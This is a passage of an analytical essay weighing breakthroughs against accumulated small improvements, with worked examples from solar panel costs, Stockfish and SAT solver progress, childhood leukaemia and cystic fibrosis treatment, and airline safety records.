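Engineers raised the efficiency of solar cells through many innovations, such as treating and texturing the cells' surfaces and adding anti-reflective coatings. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, tried to list such innovations, using the technical literature and the advice of a few industry experts. They found 81 innovations since 1970. About half affected the modules, and the others affected the rest of a solar installation, such as the mounting, the electronics and the permits.

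Many of the improvements that made solar panels cheaper came from other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics. The standard way of growing a large silicon crystal, by slowly pulling a seed crystal out of molten silicon, came from the semiconductor industry. Makers of electronic circuits already knew how to print metal contacts onto a surface through a screen. Solar firms usually had to adapt such methods before using them. For example, most of the metal pastes available in the 1970s and 1980s didn't suit a silicon surface, so researchers had to develop new ones.

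The count of 81 innovations means little by itself, because it depends on how an innovation is defined. Kavlak and colleagues warn of this and base none of their main conclusions on the count. For instance, they list crystal growing as one innovation, although it involved separate improvements to the pulling rod, the pulling method and the control of the crystal's diameter. A long list of innovations under one variable also doesn't show that the variable saved much money.

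They did estimate the effect of one innovation, the wire saw, which in the 1980s replaced an older kind of saw for slicing silicon into wafers. It wasted less silicon and worked faster, so it changed two variables in the cost equation. Under 1980 conditions, it would have cut the cost of a module from about $29 to $24 per watt. Of that saving, 88% came from using less silicon and 12% from higher output.

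Those $5 are 19% of the total fall in dollars between 1980 and 2012, but the saw's log share is only about 6%, because the calculation applies the saw first, when modules were still expensive. The saving also came gradually. Early wire saws were slower when they cut thinner wafers, the wafers broke more easily in later stages, and until the mid-1990s the wire and other supplies cost more than those for the old saw. Engineers had to adjust the wire's speed and tension and the cutting grit before the saw reached its potential.

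The wire saw was a breakthrough for saw makers, because it used a new working principle, but an incremental step for makers of solar modules, because the cell worked exactly as before. An industry that seems to advance only by small steps may therefore be drawing on breakthroughs in other industries. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry accounted for up to 23% of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012.

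### What was settled before 1980

Engineers had been improving silicon cells since the 1950s. The cost study starts in 1980, when use on Earth overtook use in space, so it excludes the cell's invention. It records no change to the module's working principle. Wentworth could fairly say that the central problem was already solved, because anyone trying to make a better saw or coating in 1980 knew the design it had to fit.

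The cost of a solar module fell by about 9% a year up to 2001 and by about 11% a year afterwards, all within the same basic design, which doesn't fit a simple version of diminishing returns. Individual sources of improvement did slow down. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% in the first period and only to 15.2% in the second. But factory growth in the second period made up for this, as the typical plant went from producing 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000.

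Not every variable can keep improving indefinitely. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so raising it to 100% would have cut the cost by only another 5%. In 2018, Kavlak and colleagues advised governments to fund research on cells made from other materials, in case silicon cells stopped improving.

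## Chess programs and SAT solvers

Greenblatt lists computer chess and SAT solving among the fields that advance through small, combinable improvements. Their progress is also better recorded than that of most industries, because many old programs still run. Researchers can run solvers from 1997 and 2022 on the same computer and count how many problems each solves.

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of their games. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the higher-rated player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, and a step's log share is its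 share of the rating points gained.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

A chess program has two main parts. The search works through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores how good each resulting position looks. Stockfish, an open-source program that volunteers develop, is the strongest in the world. Until 2020, its evaluation was a formula that experts wrote by hand, based on chess concepts.

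Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, and Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to submit each idea separately. Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, then plays the changed program against the current one. Each program gets 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move in the first round, and six times as long in the second. The number of games depends on the results. As they come in, a sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth 2 points and that it is worth nothing. The games stop once the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as the other. A change normally has to pass both rounds, and reviewers can still reject it if it makes the code too complicated.

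These tests need many games because the gains are tiny. A 2-point rating lead predicts a score of 50.3%, which is hard to tell from 50%. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250418-1232* (2025), a log of changes to Stockfish, describes a developer's proposal to remove a small piece of the search. It took 70,208 short games and 485,004 longer ones to pass the tests for whether the removal did harm. The developers are strict about the procedure. In May 2026, NextChessMove recorded that they had reverted a change because the merged code had not passed the short test.

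Most accepted changes are probably worth a point or two. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the two hypotheses as 0 and 2 points for the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the longer ones, so a change worth 1 to 1.5 points has roughly an even chance of passing each round. These figures are thresholds, not measured gains, and Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that they are in "normalized Elo", a slightly different unit. Some parts of the program are worth far more. According to NextChessMove, the developers estimated in 2018 that singular extensions (searching deeper when one move looks much better than the rest) added 60 points, while razoring (giving up early on positions that look hopeless) added 2.

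The small gains add up quickly. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top program of 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. Progress has since slowed, at least in Elo. Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 gained at most 50, 46, 46 and 44 points, respectively, over the previous major version. The last two both came out in 2026.

Top programs draw so many games that even a clear improvement moves the score only a little, so this may not be a case of diminishing returns. The developers also count results by pairs of games, in which the two programs play the same opening twice with the colours swapped. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against its predecessor as it loses. Stockfish 17 could analyse a game at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at about the same quality.

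### The switch to neural networks

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, a chess program that evaluated positions very differently. It used a neural network that had learned to judge positions by playing against itself, starting from random moves. According to *Chess & Artificial Intelligence*, after four hours of training it beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. This score of 64% equals a lead of about 100 rating points. But AlphaZero ran on specialised chips, so we can't tell from the match how much of the lead came from better software.

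Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own in August 2020. It came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and was small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates only the affected parts. Even so, Stockfish could now examine only half as many positions per second, as Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 points in each of two tests, of 60,000 and 40,000 games.

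The network was a breakthrough in evaluation, since training replaced handwritten rules, but it didn't produce an unusually large gain. Without the network's 90 points, Stockfish would still have gained about 62 points a year between versions 7 and 14, so the network was worth about a year and a half of ordinary progress. The first release to include it was 130 points stronger than the one before, according to Doggers (2020) in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, and won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish 16 gained only 50 points but won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost, so the switch to neural networks hardly stands out by that ratio.

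Most of the network's lead over the handwritten evaluation came later. The developers kept the handwritten evaluation until August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The lead had therefore grown by about 160 points in three years, though some of that may be because people had stopped improving the old evaluation. The developers had enlarged the network and trained it on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero. The Fluid process in oil refining also achieved little at first and much more after years of improvement.

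The longer record is just as smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it was a special-purpose machine and never appeared on the list. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years of progress. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the time the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, so hardware caused part of that jump.

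### Hardware and software in chess

A LessWrong post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried to separate the gains from faster hardware and better software. It first matched Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, a result too lopsided to measure the difference in strength. It then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times as fast between those years. That speed-up added 189 rating points to Stockfish 3, but it needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13.

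The gap between the two versions is 631 points when Stockfish plays itself, but only 379 on a rating list that includes many other programs. Self-play exaggerates gains, so Stockfish's own figures are probably too high as well. The post divides the 189 points gained from faster computers by each gap and concludes that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress. This looks like a mistake, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so leave out those 189 points. Adding them to the total lowers hardware's share to 23–33%. The other result gives a similar answer. Hardware improved eightfold and software 32-fold, so hardware's share is 38% on a log scale. Software therefore accounts for about 60–80% of the progress, at least in the very fast games that the author used.

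Stockfish 13 already had a neural network. The network initially added 90 points, about 14% of the 631 that Stockfish gained in self-play, and most of the rest must have come from small steps.

### Clause learning

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B", and the solver must find values for the variables that satisfy every clause, or show that no such values exist. Engineers use these programs to check chip and software designs. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of values, too many to try one by one.

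Until the late 1990s, the dominant solvers used DPLL, a method from the early 1960s named after its four inventors. The solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and then does the same for another. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries a different value, but it keeps no record of what caused the contradiction. Suppose A and B can't both be true, but it takes some searching to find this out, and the solver sets ten unrelated variables between A and B. It may then have to repeat that search for each of the 1,024 combinations of those ten variables.

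In conflict-driven clause learning, the solver traces each contradiction back to the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules them out. Here the new clause would be "not A or not B". From then on, the solver sets B to false as soon as it sets A to true. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this method in 1996 with a solver named Grasp, and modern solvers still rely on it.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a clause-learning solver in the same plain style, so the two methods can be compared without differences in programming skill affecting the result. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested them on 200 formulas with a limit of 15 minutes each. On a computer from 2019, the DPLL solver solved 4 formulas and the clause-learning solver solved 98.

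Clause learning was clearly a breakthrough, but how much it helped depends on what else the solver does. DPLL alone solved 4 formulas. When a separate program simplified each formula beforehand, DPLL solved 45 and clause learning solved 104. On a log scale, clause learning accounts for 98% of the improvement from 4 to 104 if it is added before simplification, and 26% if it is added after. The share depends on the order because the two gains overlap rather than multiply.

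### Old solvers on new computers

Fichte and colleagues mainly asked whether hardware or software had contributed more over two decades. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, each on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. The table gives the average share of the 200 formulas that each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26% | 40% |
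| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 47% | 96% |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. If the two gains had multiplied, the new solvers would have solved about 71% of the formulas on the new computer, but they solved far more. The faster computer barely helped Grasp, which went from 73 formulas to 76, while MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Part of the software gain therefore depended on the hardware, so the total gain can't be divided exactly between the two.

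*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus". Biere and colleagues object to the small and unusual set of formulas, and found that some of the old solvers had given wrong answers, which Fichte and colleagues hadn't checked for. Grasp, for example, had called an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. Biere and colleagues say that correcting the errors makes new solvers on old hardware look much better. If so, software contributed more than hardware in SAT solving, as it did in chess.

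### Rerunning past winners

For their own study, Biere and colleagues repaired the code of past competition winners and a few other historic solvers. They ran them all on computers of the same type from 2016, with formulas from six competitions and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Any difference between solvers in this test comes from software. These are some of the counts that Biere and colleagues presented:

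| Solver | What was new | 2011 formulas solved (of 300) | 2022 formulas solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, 1992 | An improved DPLL solver | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp, 1997 | Clause learning | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | Faster handling of clauses, better choice of variables | 103 | 47 |
| SatElite with MiniSat, 2005 | Simplifying the formula first | 156 | 148 |
| Glucose, 2011 | Better choice of which learned clauses to keep | 212 | 191 |
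| MapleSAT, 2016 | Separate modes for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat, 2022 | Random walks in search of good values | 249 | 281 |

For each year from 2019 to 2022, Grasp solved fewer of that year's formulas than a DPLL solver five years older, perhaps because Grasp's rule for choosing variables took very long to compute. Chaff kept clause learning but did the rest of the work with much less computation, and clause learning then produced better results.

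If everything up to Chaff counts as one breakthrough, its log share is 66% on the 2011 formulas and 40% on those from 2022. The later small steps account for the remaining 34% and 60%, so they matter more on the recent formulas. However, developers also tune their solvers on formulas from past competitions, which favours newer solvers on newer sets. The curators take part in the competition or help to run it, and they acknowledge an interest in showing progress. Still, the same trend appears on the older sets, which is fairly convincing.

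Solvers improved slowly in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The clearest jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before the search. This progress didn't carry over to every use of the solvers. Another group found that on MaxSAT, a related problem in which the solver satisfies as many clauses as it can, the winning solvers from 2016 to 2020 were mostly no better than the much older MiniSat.

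### Had people already solved the central problem?

Sakallah and Marques-Silva, who invented the SAT solver Grasp, claimed that the field had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues built their museum to refute that claim. Kissat solves six times as many of the 2022 formulas as Chaff, which dates from 2001, so progress since then has been large. All of that progress took place within clause learning, as Wentworth would expect. But Grasp's early results gave little idea of how far clause learning would go, so people may have got past the central problem without noticing, as Greenblatt suggests can happen.

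The rating list for chess also starts late, in 1984. By then programs had been searching through moves and replies for decades, and Stockfish still searches in basically the same way. The smooth trend therefore can't show how far small steps would have got without this kind of search.

The change of evaluation in 2020 is more informative, because it shows what happened to earlier small steps when a breakthrough arrived. Like the handwritten formula, the network gave the search a number for each position, so years of improvements to the search remained useful, like the snacks in Wentworth's parable. The improvements to the formula had helped Stockfish win many games, but they stopped being useful, like the parable's map of the coast road, and the developers deleted the formula in 2023.

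## Childhood leukaemia and cystic fibrosis

Doctors test changes to a treatment much as Stockfish's developers test changes to their program. In a randomised trial, they assign patients at random to the changed treatment or the current one, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the change. Most of the progress against childhood leukaemia since the 1970s came from a long series of these trials, although popular accounts of medicine favour single discoveries such as penicillin. In cystic fibrosis, by contrast, better care lengthened patients' lives for half a century, and then a new kind of drug lengthened them much faster.

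### The first cures for leukaemia

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, fills the bone marrow with immature white blood cells. In the 1960s fewer than one child in ten survived it for five years, even though doctors already had drugs to treat it. Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza (2024), in *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, trace most of the standard drugs to the 1940s through the 1960s. The drugs often produced a remission, meaning that doctors could no longer detect the disease, but it nearly always returned, often in the brain and spinal fluid, which most of the drugs barely reach.

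At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, Donald Pinkel tried to prevent this by irradiating the brain and spine before any symptoms appeared there. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) reports that a dose of 500 rad made no noticeable difference and that 1,200 rad also failed. Only 7 of the 41 children in the first three studies stayed in remission for long. Pinkel left radiation out of the fourth study, and 15 of the 21 children on full doses of the drugs developed leukaemia in the nervous system. The fifth study, which began in December 1967, combined 2,400 rad, aimed only at the head, with injections of the drug methotrexate into the spinal fluid. Of its 35 children, 32 went into remission and about half became long-term survivors.

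Hayashi and colleagues call this a major breakthrough, and it fits the definition because higher doses of the same drugs could not have solved the problem. But the drugs were old, and much of the change was doubling the radiation dose. At the time, it might have looked like one more adjustment to a treatment that kept failing.

Five-year survival also jumped in Queensland, Australia, from 6.6% in the last group of children diagnosed before 1973 to 45% in the next group, according to *Childhood cancer survival trends in Queensland 1956-80*. It then hardly changed for the rest of the decade.

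The American figures below, apart from the rough one for the 1960s, come from *Trends in childhood cancer*.

| Years of diagnosis | Survived five years | Died within five years | Fall in death rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | about 10% | about 90% | |
| 1975–79 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 51% |
| 1980–89 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 33% |
| 1990–99 | 80.8% | 19.2% | 35% |
| 2000–09 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 28% |
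| 2010–19 | 89.1% | 10.9% | 22% |

Survival in the large American trials rose in much the same way. Trigg, Sather and colleagues reported in *Ten-year survival of children with acute lymphoblastic leukemia* that 73% of the children who joined between 1983 and 1989 were alive ten years later. Five-year survival was 83.7% for children diagnosed in 1990–94 and 90.4% for those diagnosed in 2000–05, according to ecancer's *Largest ever study of childhood ALL shows improving survival* (2012).

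If progress up to the late 1970s counts as the breakthrough and later progress as small steps, the small steps' log share is 21% measured by survival and 66% measured by deaths. It is 43% measured by the number of survivors per death, which treats survival and deaths evenly. Deaths seem the better measure of what the trials achieved, because a treatment that prevents a third of the remaining deaths counts equally whenever it arrives.

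### How the leukaemia trials built on one another

After Pinkel's fifth study, doctors mostly changed the combination, dose and timing of known drugs. Haig Riehm's group in West Berlin gave the eight most effective drugs in a single eight-week course. In the late 1970s the group began repeating a modified version of the course later in the treatment, and more high-risk children survived. American doctors then compared a treatment based on Berlin's with one from New York. The Berlin-based treatment worked better and became the basis for treating high-risk children in the US. When the German doctors left out the repeat course for lower-risk children, the results were significantly worse.

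Many other changes failed. Doubling the repeat course helped medium-risk children in one trial, but did not help standard-risk or high-risk children in two later ones. Monthly doses of vincristine and a steroid improved results in older trials but not in newer ones. Pui, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, report that researchers attribute this difference to stronger treatment in the early months. The benefits of the monthly doses and the stronger early treatment overlapped, as those of clause learning and simplification do in SAT solvers.

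Doctors also learned to treat the disease less intensively. Children under ten did as well with three drugs in the first phase of treatment as with four, and spent fewer days in hospital. An analysis of 47 trials showed that injections into the spinal fluid could generally replace radiation, which had been central to Pinkel's success. These changes mattered a great deal to the children, but they don't show up in survival rates.

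The trials could build on one another partly because they measured the same outcomes, death and relapse, which leave little room for interpretation. In 1995 the major research groups also began agreeing on common criteria for reporting their results. Detecting small gains requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 80% to 85%, a trial needs about 1,800 children, far more than one hospital could recruit in a reasonable time. Cooperative groups therefore ran the same trial at many hospitals. Between 1990 and 2005, more than half of all Americans under 20 with the disease joined the trials of one such network, the Children's Oncology Group.

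The treatment that did best in one trial usually became the control in the next, so a new treatment had to beat the best one so far. Testing treatments this way is much slower than testing a chess program, because doctors have to wait years to see which patients relapse.

Stephen Hunger, an investigator on the study of the trials from 1990 to 2005, credited the gains in those years to better use of existing drugs, not to new ones. A later exception was imatinib, which blocks the abnormal protein behind a subtype in which two chromosomes have swapped pieces. About 70% of children with this subtype who received imatinib were alive and free of relapse after five years, compared with 28% in an earlier group. This was not a randomised comparison, but the difference is large.

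### Blinatumomab

The gains from chemotherapy eventually slowed. The national death rate fell by 35% between the 1980s and the 1990s, but by only 22% between the 2000s and the 2010s, which fits Mokyr's view about diminishing returns. *Integrating Blinatumomab in the Frontline Treatment in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* suggests that chemotherapy had become as intense as patients could tolerate. It also describes survival as stable for nearly two decades, which is a little strong given that the death rate was still falling.

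Whereas most chemotherapy poisons dividing cells, the antibody drug blinatumomab attaches at one end to a protein on a leukaemia cell and at the other to a T cell, an immune cell that can then kill the leukaemia cell. Doctors first used it on patients in whom other treatments had failed. American regulators approved it for such adults in 2014 and for children in 2018, according to *A Decade of Transformation in the Management of Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*.

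The Children's Oncology Group then tested blinatumomab as part of children's first treatment. *Blinatumomab in Standard-Risk B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia in Children* (2024) reports the results for 1,440 children with standard-risk disease and an average or higher risk of relapse. The trial randomly assigned 722 of them to chemotherapy alone and 718 to chemotherapy plus two 28-day cycles of blinatumomab. At the first planned analysis, the monitoring committee recommended that the researchers stop assigning children to chemotherapy alone. An estimated 96.0% of children in the blinatumomab group were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 87.9% in the chemotherapy-only group. Severe immune reactions and seizures were rare, but among children at average risk of relapse, those on blinatumomab had more bloodstream and catheter infections.

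The ASCO Post reports a 61% reduction in relapses, deaths and other such events. A cut of this size would take about 25 years at the average rate at which the death rate fell from the late 1970s to the 2010s. The reduction is therefore a large discontinuity if deaths fall as much as relapses do. Deaths may fall less, because doctors can cure some of the children who relapse, and the typical child had been in the trial for only two and a half years.

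If we generously assume that blinatumomab cuts deaths by 61% among all children with the disease, it would account for 31% of the whole fall in deaths since the 1960s on a log scale, compared with 23% for the gains up to the late 1970s and 46% for the small steps in between. Both groups in the trial also received chemotherapy, so the new drug made none of the earlier work obsolete. The drug is much less impressive by itself. It extended median survival from 4.0 months to 7.7 among adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, though these patients are much harder to treat.

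### Cystic fibrosis before the new drugs

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease caused by faults in a gene called CFTR, which carries the instructions for a protein channel that lets chloride pass in and out of cells. Without a working channel, mucus and other fluids become thick and sticky. They block the ducts that carry digestive enzymes from the pancreas, so children struggle to absorb food. Thick mucus also clogs the lungs, where bacteria cause repeated infections. In 1960, according to Cystic Fibrosis Canada, children with the disease had a life expectancy of five years.

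For decades doctors could treat only the consequences of cystic fibrosis. They gave enzyme pills and nutritional support, used physiotherapy to clear mucus from the airways, and treated infections with antibiotics. Some patients whose lungs still failed received a transplant.

Cystic fibrosis registries track progress by median predicted survival, the age that half of the babies born in a given period would reach if that period's death rates persisted. In the US it rose from 34 years in 2000–04 to 38 and 40 years in the next two five-year periods and 46 years in 2015–19, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *2024 Patient Registry Highlights*.

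Patients' prospects also depended on where they were treated. *Survival of people with cystic fibrosis in Australia* reports median survival of 48.9 years for 2005–09, almost eleven years above the American figure for the same period. A gap of about ten years remained a decade later. Registries differ in their methods and their patients, so differences in care may not explain the whole gap. Access to clinics also varied within the US. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Understanding What Affects CF Health Experiences and Outcomes* reports that infants of colour are often older and less well nourished at their first visit to a specialist centre. Some of the possible gain therefore required only better use of existing treatments in more places.

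### Drugs that correct the protein

Researchers identified the CFTR gene in 1989, but the first drug to act on the faulty protein, ivacaftor, reached patients only in 2012. The protein is a channel, and in some patients it reaches the cell's surface but rarely opens. Ivacaftor helps it stay open. The drug worked very well, but only a small group of patients had mutations it could treat.

With the most common mutation, the protein instead folds badly, and the cell destroys most of it before it reaches the surface. Patients with this mutation need a drug called a corrector, which helps the protein fold, as well as one that helps the channel open. The first such combinations had much more modest benefits. In late 2019 American regulators approved a combination of ivacaftor and two correctors, elexacaftor and tezacaftor, which act on the protein in different ways. *Modeling cystic fibrosis patient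 prognosis* reports that this combination extended highly effective treatment to nearly 90% of American patients.

The effects were quick. *CFTR Modulators in People with Cystic Fibrosis* describes a French study of 245 patients with advanced disease, whose lungs typically worked at 29% of the level expected in a healthy person. Their lung function rose by an average of 15.1 percentage points, and the number who needed feeding tubes fell by half. Orenti (2026) found that the average lung function of adults without a transplant in 20 European countries rose from 66.1% of the expected level in 2014 to 78.8% in 2024. Newsbomb's *Περισσότεροι από τους μισούς Ευρωπαίους με κυστική ίνωση είναι πλέον ενήλικες* (2026) reported that use of the triple combination in the same study rose from 2% in 2019 to 71% in 2024.

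American surgeons performed 249 lung transplants on people with cystic fibrosis in 2019 and 61 in 2024. Only one child had the operation in 2024, according to *Indications for pediatric lung transplantation in 2025*. The share of adults who needed intravenous antibiotics for a flare-up of lung symptoms fell from 40% to 15% over the same five years.

Median predicted survival in cystic fibrosis reached 65 years for 2020–24, and the latest registry figure, for 2021–25, is 66. The prediction could rise so fast because it is calculated from current death rates at every age. Drugs that help today's adults therefore immediately raise the prediction for today's babies, even though nobody has yet taken these drugs for a full lifetime.

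### How much the new drugs added

Since years of life add up rather than multiply, it makes sense to split this gain in years instead of on a log scale. The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Starting point | Gain up to 2015–19 | Gain from then to 2021–25 | Share after 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, about 5 years | 41 years | 20 years | 33% |
| 2000–04, 34 years | 12 years | 20 years | 63% |

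The first row is rough because the Canadian life expectancy for 1960 and the American registry's median are different measures. The split also slightly understates the new drugs' contribution, since a few were already in use by 2015–19.

Older kinds of care, though, might have kept improving after 2019. At the pace of the previous fifteen years, predicted survival would have reached about 51 by 2021–25, so the drugs would account for around 15 of the 20 years gained. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation estimates that median survival for people the drugs can't help is about two decades lower, at roughly 46, the same as the figure for everyone in 2015–19. This suggests that the drugs account for nearly all of the recent gain. But these patients have different mutations, are more often Black or Hispanic, and may on average have had worse access to care before the drugs existed.

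Someone who favours small steps could rightly object that the older care kept patients alive long enough to benefit from the new drugs. The number of Americans over 50 in the registry rose from 355 in 2004 to 1,961 in 2019, before the triple combination could have had much effect. Albert Faro, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's chief medical officer, still lists diagnosis, guidelines and infection control alongside the new drugs as reasons for longer survival. Like the improvements to an old product in the cost example, the older care was worth having even if it did nothing to bring the drugs closer. It probably did help a little, because the registry and the network of clinics gave researchers patients and data for their trials.

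But clinics could improve physiotherapy and antibiotics for decades without getting any closer to a drug that corrects the faulty protein behind the disease. The people working on the cause needed other methods.

The new drugs also came from years of small steps. Chemists screened large numbers of compounds and modified the promising ones, and thirty years passed between the discovery of the gene and the triple combination. The breakthrough was the idea of repairing the protein rather than treating the damage, and ivacaftor was the first drug to show that this could work in patients. The triple combination caused the jump in survival, but it was strictly an incremental step, since it added a better corrector to an existing combination. Fluid cracking and Stockfish's neural network followed a similar course.

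Even with those refinements, the drugs need some CFTR protein to work on. In Asimov Press' *Trying to Cure My Cystic Fibrosis* (2026), a researcher whose lungs make no working CFTR protein explains why he is working on gene therapy instead.

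## Safety in aviation, on roads and in software

Safety engineers try to prevent rare events, so their progress is harder to measure than an engine's use of coal. A real improvement may make no visible difference for years, and one bad crash can spoil a good record. But airlines, carmakers and the developers of Google's Android phone software have long enough records to compare with the earlier cases.

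### Deaths per boarding

Arnold Barnett, a management professor at MIT, measures air safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. In *Airline Safety* (2019), he calls the more common measure, deaths per mile flown, "a troubled statistic". Much of the danger comes at take-off and landing, so longer flights lower the deaths per mile even if no flight gets safer.

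The worldwide figures below come from MIT News' *Study*, which reports a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. They cover accidents and deliberate attacks. The yearly falls are measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Gain | Yearly fall in risk | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | | | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times | 7% | 21% |
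| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 5% | 15% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 7% | 20% |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 10% | 29% |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 7% | 15% |

Flying became 39 times safer, and no decade produced as much as a third of the gain. There is no sign of diminishing returns either. (As with leukaemia, survival would be a poor measure of this progress, since it only went from 99.9997% to 99.99999%.)

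Averaging over decades makes the trend look smoother than it was. In 2017 only seven of about four billion passengers died in accidents. In the safer countries, which include the US, most of Europe, China, India and Brazil, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, 123 of them on one Chinese flight. AirAdvisor's *Air Traffic Fatalities Statistics* attributes 77% of on-board deaths in 2025 to two crashes, of an Air India flight and an American Eagle flight. These killed 305 people on board, so the year's total was about 400. If roughly five billion people flew, that is one death per 12 or 13 million passengers, about the same as in 2018–22. One year is weak evidence of a trend, though. In The Daily Beast's *Are U.S. Skies Safe?*, Barnett called the three major crashes in about a month around the start of 2025 a coincidence.

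The risk also differs widely between countries. In 2018–22 it was about 1 in 80 million in the safer countries and roughly 1 in 2.2 million, or 36.5 times higher, in the rest of the world. The latter risk is a little worse than the world average for 1998–2007. The less safe countries also halved their risk in the latest period, but they could probably gain far more by copying what the safer countries already do, as clinics could with cystic fibrosis.

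Like the rating list for chess, this record starts late. By 1968 jets had already replaced propeller aircraft on most major routes, so the table can't show how much the change to jets contributed.

### How airlines learn from crashes

After a crash, investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and publish the causes they find. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board does this and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to make airlines adopt them. Barnett suggests that these two agencies helped to make flying safer, along with better training and devices such as collision-avoidance systems. But his study measures the trend and does little to explain it, so it can't be used to work out what share of the improvement, on a log scale, came from each.

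Ground-proximity warnings show how the process works. For decades, crews occasionally flew sound aircraft into mountains because they didn't realise how low they were. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Within weeks, the FAA ordered airlines to fit large jets with an existing alarm that few of them carried. The alarm uses a radio beam to measure the aircraft's height above the ground, and sounds if that height is shrinking too fast.

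The investigation also found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the government therefore set up a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report their own near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report to the FAA, which can take away their licences. The FAA also waives most penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they give engineers many more chances to find a problem.

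The first alarms used a beam that pointed straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, only about 12 seconds after its alarm sounded, and 159 people died. Engineers were already working on a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier. The FAA made it compulsory in stages in the early 2000s.

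Both alarms were incremental steps, because the aircraft flew as before. The second also used satellite navigation and digital maps from outside the industry, much as solar firms used the wire saw. These small steps were so effective because each one dealt with a whole class of accident on every aircraft that carried it.

This way of learning depends on each failure being limited. A crash kills the people on one aircraft, but engineers can still fix thousands of similar ones. Failures of advanced AI may not be limited in this way. Learning from accidents also works best for hazards that leave wreckage. Covid-19 infections on aircraft left none, but Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that they led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people who caught the virus from someone infected on a flight. The table excludes these deaths because Barnett and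 Reig Torra count them separately.

### Lives saved by seat belts and other devices

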